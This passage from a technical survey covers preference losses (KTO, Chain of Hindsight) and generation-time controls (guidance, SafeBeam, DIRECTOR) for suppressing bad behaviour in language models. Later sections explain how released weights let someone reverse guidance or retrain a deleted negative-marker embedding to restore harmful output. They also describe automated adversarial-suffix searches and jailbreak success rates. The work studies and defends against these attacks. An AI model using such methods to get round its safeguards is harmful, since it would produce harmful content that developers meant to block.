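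With an unlikelihood loss, a good response that has the negative marker does more harm than under removal or masking, because training lowers the probability of good text. In the earlier example, the probability of "The" would be 0.96 with the positive or neutral default, 0.57 with the learned rater and 0.06 with the negative default. An unlikelihood loss is therefore a poor match for the negative default, and it is safest when only text that people have rejected has the negative marker.

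### KTO

Preference losses also push rejected responses down, but they measure the change from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model. Whereas DPO needs pairs of responses, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss that needs only a verdict of good or bad on single responses, which is the kind of rating in the running example. It doesn't use markers at all. For each response, let

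r = log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)],

the change in the response's log-probability since training began. Let z₀ be the average of r over the model's own responses, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved. The loss is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for an approved response
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a rejected response

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each group counts, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Its shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

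The curve limits how far training pushes down the probability of a rejected response. With β at its default of 0.1 and z₀ near zero, the push has fallen to about 3 percent of its initial strength when r reaches −50. In a 100-token response, each token's probability has by then dropped to about 61 percent of its original value on average. An unlikelihood loss would still push on a given token with 61 percent of its initial strength at that point. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, so that the push never weakened, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

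Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the learning rate is too high, KTO still lowers the probability of approved responses along with rejected ones. The lost probability must then go to text in neither group, which nobody has judged.

The weights let KTO handle uneven numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the approved group, after weighting, is between 1 and 1.5 times as large as the rejected group. In one test, they discarded 90 percent of the approved responses and set λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still matched or beat DPO trained on all the data. KTO also doesn't need two responses to each prompt. Mistral-7B, an open model, won 65.2 percent of comparisons with reference answers after KTO on every response in a dataset, 63.1 percent after KTO on one response per prompt, and 60.0 percent after DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for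 Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

### How KTO compares with markers

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested marker-conditioned fine-tuning, but did not compare it directly with KTO. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three sets of human preferences, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with reference answers that people had preferred. DPO and a simplified form of PPO did at least as well as marker-conditioned fine-tuning at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. In another experiment with the same GPT-4 comparison, KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed ordinary fine-tuning. Without ordinary fine-tuning first, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models.

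Together, these results suggest that KTO is better than markers for large models, but the evidence is indirect. Every training example had a human verdict, so the experiments don't show which method makes better use of unrated data. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from any of the methods in the first comparison, which makes the ranking at those sizes uninformative.

The effect of wrong markers under KTO depends on the weights. With the negative default, there are 600 approved responses and 9,400 others, so a developer who wants the two groups to count equally would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 15.7. With s as the chance of a rating and g as the chance of approval, the net push on a kind of response at the start of training is proportional to

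15.7 · s · g − (1 − s · g).

If raters saw a random tenth of the data, the push is positive whenever g is above 0.6, the average approval rate. Responses that people like more than average therefore become more likely, even though 5,400 good responses have the wrong marker. Without the extra weight, the push would be negative for every kind of response.

Selective rating can undo this. In the earlier example, raters saw 15 percent of short responses and 5 percent of long ones. KTO would then push up short responses with g above 0.4. A long response would need a g above 1.2, which is impossible, so KTO would push down all long responses, however good. A model conditioned on the positive marker would still write long responses, but less often than it should.

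KTO has some tolerance for wrong markers, because the gradient from a response shrinks when r is far from z₀ in either direction. If training on similar approved responses has already made a response wrongly marked as bad much more likely, the marker has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that difficult but correctly labelled examples can also have little effect for the same reason. The tolerance develops only during training, since every response starts at r = 0, where the gradient is largest.

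### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) keeps the ordinary loss but changes the context in which the model sees bad answers. It puts a bad and a good answer to the same prompt in one sequence, each after a phrase such as "a bad answer is" or "a good answer is", so the model can compare the two while it learns to predict the later one. At generation, the model receives only the positive phrase.

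The good and bad answers in such datasets are often similar, so the model could do well in training by copying the earlier answer. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0 to 5 percent of the past tokens from the model. Nearly all of the earlier answer stays visible, so this makes copying less reliable but doesn't prevent it. To preserve the model's general ability, they also added a loss term for predicting ordinary pretraining text. They used both measures in the methods they compared against as well.

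The Chain of Hindsight paper describes the loss in two ways. One passage applies it to every token outside the feedback phrases, so the model trains on both answers. Another averages it over the last answer only. The second version excludes a bad answer from the loss only when it comes first, and at least half of the 24 phrase templates listed in the paper put it last. Under either version, the model therefore learns to write bad answers after a negative phrase, as in ordinary marker-conditioned training, so Chain of Hindsight does not remove the source of leakage. Three of the templates, as printed, attach the positive phrase to the bad answer, which is probably a typing error.

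Liu and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions. They then hired 75 people to compare the results with those of other methods. The figures show how often people preferred each side, in percent, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Other method | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: other method | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: other method |
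|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Marker-conditioned fine-tuning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuning with unlikelihood loss | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Chain of Hindsight beat fine-tuning with an unlikelihood loss by far the widest margin, which suggests that adding this loss made fine-tuning worse. An automatic test on dialogue also showed a decline, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss harms text generation. Chain of Hindsight beat marker-conditioned fine-tuning by only slightly less than it beat fine-tuning on good answers alone, so ordinary markers seem to have helped a little. Chain of Hindsight's larger gain may come from showing the model both answers together. The varied wording of the feedback mattered less, since people had no preference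 in 74.3 percent of comparisons between versions with and without it.

The method requires longer sequences, which take more computing power, and with small models it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs at least two answers to the same prompt. If the developer pairs an approved answer with an unrated one and labels the unrated one as bad when it is actually good, the model learns to write good text when given the negative phrase. If the approved answer comes second, the model also learns from a false example of improvement.

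A developer can avoid both problems by using only human comparisons for the pairs and adding the unrated text separately. Liu and colleagues did this with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, which they treated as positive examples with no negative counterpart. Human judges preferred the resulting model to Koala, an earlier model fine-tuned on such conversations. A developer who also wants to avoid training on bad answers could put the bad answer first in every pair and mask its loss, so that the good answer provides the later text that masking requires. Liu and colleagues did not test that version separately.

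## Controlling markers when the model generates

A developer can also leave the bad behaviour in the model and try to control when it appears. These controls act while the model generates text, so the developer can usually adjust them without further training. They still depend on what the model learned about each marker, which depends on how the developer marked the unrated data.

### Fixing, blocking and deleting markers

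The simplest control is a template that puts the positive marker before every response. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, users can't leave the marker out. The developer should also strip markers from users' messages, because a negative marker there could act like one in the template. Stripping is easy for special tokens but harder for markers made of ordinary words, such as "Advantage: negative".

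If the training loss covered the markers, the model may also write one itself. Blocking prevents this by setting the marker's probability to zero before each token is drawn. For code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the negative marker. The model had learned that nearly every line begins with a marker, so it could still write the positive one before each new line, and they deleted these markers afterwards. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both markers, so the positive marker appeared only once, at the start of the text.

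Suppose the model gives the negative marker a 5 percent chance at the start of a line and the positive marker 95 percent. If the developer blocks only the negative marker, the model always writes the positive one, which renews the positive marker's effect. If the developer blocks both, the model has to begin the sentence without a marker, as only 1 percent of training sentences did. Blocking only the negative marker therefore seems safer for long responses. Korbak and colleagues' samples had at most 128 tokens, so their results don't show how long a single marker keeps its effect.

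A developer who releases the model's weights has no control over the template. One proposal is to delete the negative marker's embedding, the list of numbers through which the token enters the network, before release. Without it, nobody can put the negative marker in a prompt. But the parameters that produce bad text in response to the marker remain, and someone with the weights could train a replacement embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, an embedding has only 768 numbers.

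Deletion also has no effect on requests without a marker, which still lead to bad text about 40 percent of the time in the running example, and it does not reduce leakage. In the tiny model used earlier, the bad answer reached 77 percent under the positive marker because of a number that all markers share, and deleting one marker's embedding leaves that number unchanged. A more thorough version would also remove the embedding's direction from the network's internal activity, which might disable other inputs that work through the same direction. But in the experiments with the quarantine token, ordinary synonyms brought back harmful advice, which suggests that a behaviour can have many cues.

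### Guidance

Guidance makes the positive marker's effect stronger than it was after training. At each step, the model predicts the next token once with the positive marker and once with a baseline, usually the neutral marker. The score of each possible token is

score = log p(token | neutral) + w · [log p(token | positive) − log p(token | neutral)].

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities. A weight w of 0 gives the neutral prediction, 1 gives the ordinary prediction under the positive marker, and higher weights exaggerate the difference between the two. The method comes from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance.

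Suppose a reply can begin with "Sure" or "Ugh":

| | Sure | Ugh |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the neutral marker | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability with the positive marker | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Difference of the logarithms | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| Score at w = 2 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| Probability at w = 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

At w = 3, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.97.

If raters saw a random sample, then by the general formula, the ratio of a token's two probabilities is proportional to the approval rate of the responses that continue with that token. Guidance therefore multiplies the token's neutral probability by this approval rate raised to the power w. In the example, 60 percent of all replies are good, so people approve of 80 percent of replies that begin with "Sure" and 30 percent of those that begin with "Ugh". At w = 2, the two words have weights of 0.6 · 0.8² = 0.384 and 0.4 · 0.3² = 0.036,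 so "Sure" again has a probability of 91 percent.

Amin and colleagues use the same formula for robot actions and cite a proof that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. The proof assumes that better actions are more likely to count as an improvement and that the probabilities are exact. A trained model only estimates these probabilities, and guidance multiplies its errors along with the real differences.

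### Subtracting the neutral or the negative marker

A developer can also use the negative marker as the baseline. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both kinds of baseline in image generation, where the baseline is often an empty prompt or a list of faults such as "bad quality, deformed". The negative marker gives a larger contrast than the neutral one. In the example, the neutral prediction is a mixture of 60 percent positive and 40 percent negative, so the probability of "Sure" under the negative marker must be 0.3. At w = 2, subtracting the negative prediction raises "Sure" to 97 percent, compared with 91 percent when subtracting the neutral prediction.

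How well either choice works depends on how unrated data is marked. The following table gives the probability of "Sure" in the example, assuming that raters saw a random tenth of the data and that the learned rater is right 85 percent of the time regardless of the first word. Under the neutral rule, the neutral marker serves as the unmarked baseline. The other rules have a baseline only if markers are randomly removed during training.

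| Unrated responses get | Positive marker, w = 1 | Negative marker, w = 1 | w = 2, subtracting unmarked | w = 2, subtracting negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the positive marker | 61% | 30% | 62% | 85% |
| the negative marker | 80% | 59% | 91% | 92% |
| the neutral marker | 80% | 30% | 91% | 97% |
| a learned rater's prediction | 75% | 39% | 86% | 93% |

With the positive default, the model's predictions are almost the same with the positive marker as with no marker, so subtracting the unmarked predictions has little effect. Subtracting the negative-marker predictions recovers much of the information in the ratings, because only rejected responses carry that marker. With the negative default, most of the data carries the negative marker, so the two baselines are nearly interchangeable.

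The table assumes perfect training. Under the positive and neutral defaults, where subtracting the negative marker has the greatest advantage, the model learns that marker from only 400 rejected responses. An error in the log-probability under the baseline is multiplied by w − 1, so a poorly learned negative marker does more harm as w grows.

Selective rating can make the neutral baseline worse. In the earlier example, where raters read three times as many short responses as long ones, three quarters of positively marked responses are short under the neutral default. If guidance acted on whole responses, subtracting the neutral marker at w = 2 would raise this share to 91 percent, although short responses are no better than long ones. Subtracting the negative marker instead would leave it at 75 percent, because short responses make up the same share of approved and rejected text. Under the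 positive default, subtracting the negative marker would lower the share to 23 percent, because most rejected responses are short and unrated responses are marked positive.

The contrast between two markers can also steer a different model. *GeDi* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to turn a model trained with control codes into a classifier that estimates how well a text fits each code. These estimates then guide another language model as it generates text. In principle, a small model trained on marked examples could steer a large one that never trained on the rejected text.

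If a developer releases the weights, people can run guidance in reverse. A negative w moves the output away from the positive marker and towards bad text, even if the developer has deleted the negative marker's embedding. As long as the model can predict text with and without the positive marker, the difference between the two predictions reveals much of what the negative marker stood for.

### Large weights

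A large w can favour words that are unlikely under both markers. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.5 with the neutral marker and 0.6 with the positive one, while a rare word has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001. At w = 1, the common word is 600 times as likely as the rare one. At w = 5, the rare word is about eight times as likely as the common one, because the ratio of its two probabilities, which is ten, is raised to the fifth power. A model's estimates of these ratios are also least reliable when the probabilities are very small, so the rare word may be an error.

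*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) addresses this with a plausibility cutoff, which rules out any word whose probability under the normal prompt is too low, however strongly guidance favours it. For example, a developer could keep only words at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which would exclude the rare word above. The paper reports that the cutoff works well in practice, although the result no longer has a strict probabilistic interpretation.

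Robot policies provide the most direct evidence on quality markers. Amin and colleagues removed the advantage marker from 30 percent of training examples. They found that high weights could push actions to the edge of what the model had learned, which made the robot's movements too aggressive, so they evaluated the robot at w = 1 by default and used moderate weights, such as 1.5 to 2.5, when these helped. To make the policy more selective, they mainly set a stricter threshold for the positive marker during training. A higher threshold leaves fewer positive examples, but the model trains directly on the behaviour it should produce and does not have to extrapolate.

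*SENTINEL* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a humanoid robot that follows spoken-style text commands. Its method contrasts predictions made with and without the command. Raising w from 1 to 5 made the movements match the commands better but lowered the success rate, probably because the robot became less stable. The commands specify what to do, not how well to do it, so this is only indirect evidence about quality markers.

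In language models, the cost of stronger guidance varies by task. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) tested models that write by refining a whole text in steps, and compared a fixed weight with weights that change along the way. The table shows how often the text met the requirement, with its perplexity in brackets (lower is better):

| Task | Fixed weight | Weight rising steadily |
|---|---|---|
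| Include given keywords | 71.4% (61.3) | 73.8% (62.0) |
| Match a given length | 76.0% (301.9) | 85.4% (374.8) |
| Turn negative text positive | 32.8% (137.2) | 38.0% (301.3) |

The keywords barely reduced fluency, but perplexity more than doubled when the models turned negative text positive. Guidance can also make text less varied. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that image generators are known to lose diversity when guidance makes them match the prompt more closely. The extra prediction at every step adds computation, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment* observes that guidance is not widely used when running large language models.

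### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

A model's predictions of markers can also serve as a warning. *Safety Pretraining* does this with the harmfulness tags described earlier, which appear only in flagged text. The model has to learn to predict the tags, so they can't be masked from the loss. After training, the probability the model assigns to the tag as the next token indicates whether the text so far looks harmful.

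The decoding method, SafeBeam, modifies beam search, which keeps several partial texts, called beams, and extends them in parallel. At each step it:

1. extends every beam with several likely next tokens;
2. computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extended text;
3. discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability;
4. keeps the most likely texts among the rest as the new beams.

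Tags make up about 5 percent of the positions in flagged text, so a model that puts the probability of harm at 1 should give the tag a probability of about 0.05. By the same reasoning as in Elkan and Noto's formula, a tag probability of 0.03 suggests a 60 percent chance that the text is harmful. But a long text without tags is evidence of safety, because flagged text would go 50 tokens without a tag only about 8 percent of the time. The tag's probability should therefore fall as the model generates untagged text, even if the content is harmful. SafeBeam mostly avoids this problem because it compares candidates of the same length, but a fixed alarm threshold would not.

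Ranking has a weakness too, because SafeBeam discards half of the candidates whether or not they are harmful. If every candidate is harmful, it continues with the least suspicious ones. A developer can add a stopping rule for such cases. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), generation stops if the model writes the tag, and the developer can then substitute a standard refusal.

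*Safety Pretraining* tested the method in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Before any instruction tuning, it was 44 percent with ordinary pretraining and 11 percent with the full method. Instruction tuning that included refusals brought it close to zero for all models, but further training on school mathematics, which contained nothing harmful, undid much of this. These are the rates after the mathematics training:

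| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Most of the fall from 38.8 to 8.4 percent came from rewriting and adding data. Tags with SafeBeam account for the last 11.6 points, more than halving the rate that remained. The increase after training on only the safest text supports the argument that a model needs some exposure to bad text to handle it well.

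When the team pretrained a model in the ordinary way and added tags only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30 percent. They compare this with about 8 percent for a model with tags in pretraining, but that model apparently also had the rewritten data, the refusals and the moral education. In a fairer comparison, tags reduced the rate by about a quarter when added late (from 38.8 to 30 percent) and by more than half when added in pretraining (from 20.0 to 8.4 percent). This still favours early tags, but by less than the team's comparison does.

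### DIRECTOR

In *DIRECTOR* (2022), Arora, Shuster and colleagues avoid the question of how to mark unrated text altogether. Their model has two outputs, called heads, on top of a shared network. The language head learns to predict the next token from ordinary text that nobody has rated. The classifier head learns only from rated text, and estimates for each possible next token whether the text would still be acceptable with that token added. Generation combines them:

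p(token) ∝ p_language(token) · p_classifier(good | text so far, token)^γ.

Here γ has the same role as w in guidance. If the language head gives "Sure" and "Ugh" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the classifier gives them 0.8 and 0.3, then γ = 2 makes "Sure" 91 percent likely, as before. The developer doesn't need to assume a value for q, because unrated text never receives a marker. Selective rating also matters less, for the same reason as with a learned rater, as long as people rated some text of every kind.

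Arora and colleagues used a chatbot with 400 million parameters and prompted it with toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. A separately trained classifier judged whether the replies were safe. They also measured how closely the model's replies in ordinary conversations overlapped with human ones:

| Method | Safe replies | Overlap in ordinary chat | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 |
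| Choosing among finished replies | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE, a separate classifier at each token | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| DIRECTOR with the language model frozen | 77.5% | 0.157 | 0.52 |

Human judges also rated DIRECTOR's replies safe more often (107 of 150, compared with 54 of 150 for the ordinary model). The frozen version did much worse than the full one, so training the classifier has to change the shared network too.

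Each rated text trains the classifier only on the token that actually came next, so its judgments of all other tokens at that point are untrained. Adding a loss term that keeps those judgments near 0.5 raised the share of safe replies to 93.3 percent. The untrained judgments would probably be a bigger problem with 1,000 ratings than with the large public datasets that Arora and colleagues used. The bad behaviour also remains in the language head, so anyone who can set γ to zero can restore the ordinary predictions.

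### Further fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning on unmarked data does not train the model to preserve the difference between markers. If the developer keeps the positive marker in the template during fine-tuning, the model also learns to associate that marker with the new data, whatever its quality. Korbak and colleagues' fine-tuning tests involved no generation, so they don't show whether the markers still worked afterwards.

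The mathematics test in *Safety Pretraining* is better evidence that a marker's meaning can survive fine-tuning. However, the instruction-tuning data used before the test included some tagged harmful responses, which refreshed the association between tag and content. The results may be less durable for a developer who fine-tunes without such examples.

Sam and colleagues studied when in pretraining to introduce the tags and the rewritten data. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced them at the beginning, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning gave the lowest attack success rate, including after the mathematics training. It also gave the clearest internal separation of safe and harmful text. With ordinary sampling, models that started after 20 or 60 percent were the safest before fine-tuning, and those that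 started after about 20 percent best kept their safety through the mathematics training. Models that started earlier also saw more tagged and rewritten text, but safety did not rise steadily with that amount, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

The intervention did little harm to ordinary usefulness. Average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning were 37.2 percent when the intervention started earliest and 36.1 percent without it. SafeBeam refused slightly more harmless requests when the intervention started early, but a larger share of its remaining answers was helpful.

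### Hostile prompts

Guidance can help when the context of a request favours bad text. In an earlier example, the context appeared 20 times as often before bad responses as before good ones, and the chance of a bad response was still 68 percent under the learned rater's positive marker. If the marker and context are independent once quality is known, guidance with w = 2 and an unmarked baseline applies the marker's factor of 6.4 twice and lowers the chance to 25 percent. With the positive default, the chance stays at about 92 percent. A prompt written to defeat the marker could break this independence, for example by making the predictions under the two markers nearly identical, so that guidance has little difference to amplify.

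No marker method has stopped a determined search for harmful prompts. In Korbak and colleagues' search, the scores for bad output were still rising at the end with markers and with every other method that used feedback. Sam and colleagues used an automated search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. With SafeBeam, models whose intervention began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining resisted this search significantly better than those whose intervention began at the start, the reverse of the result for ordinary harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the starting time didn't noticeably affect how well the search worked.
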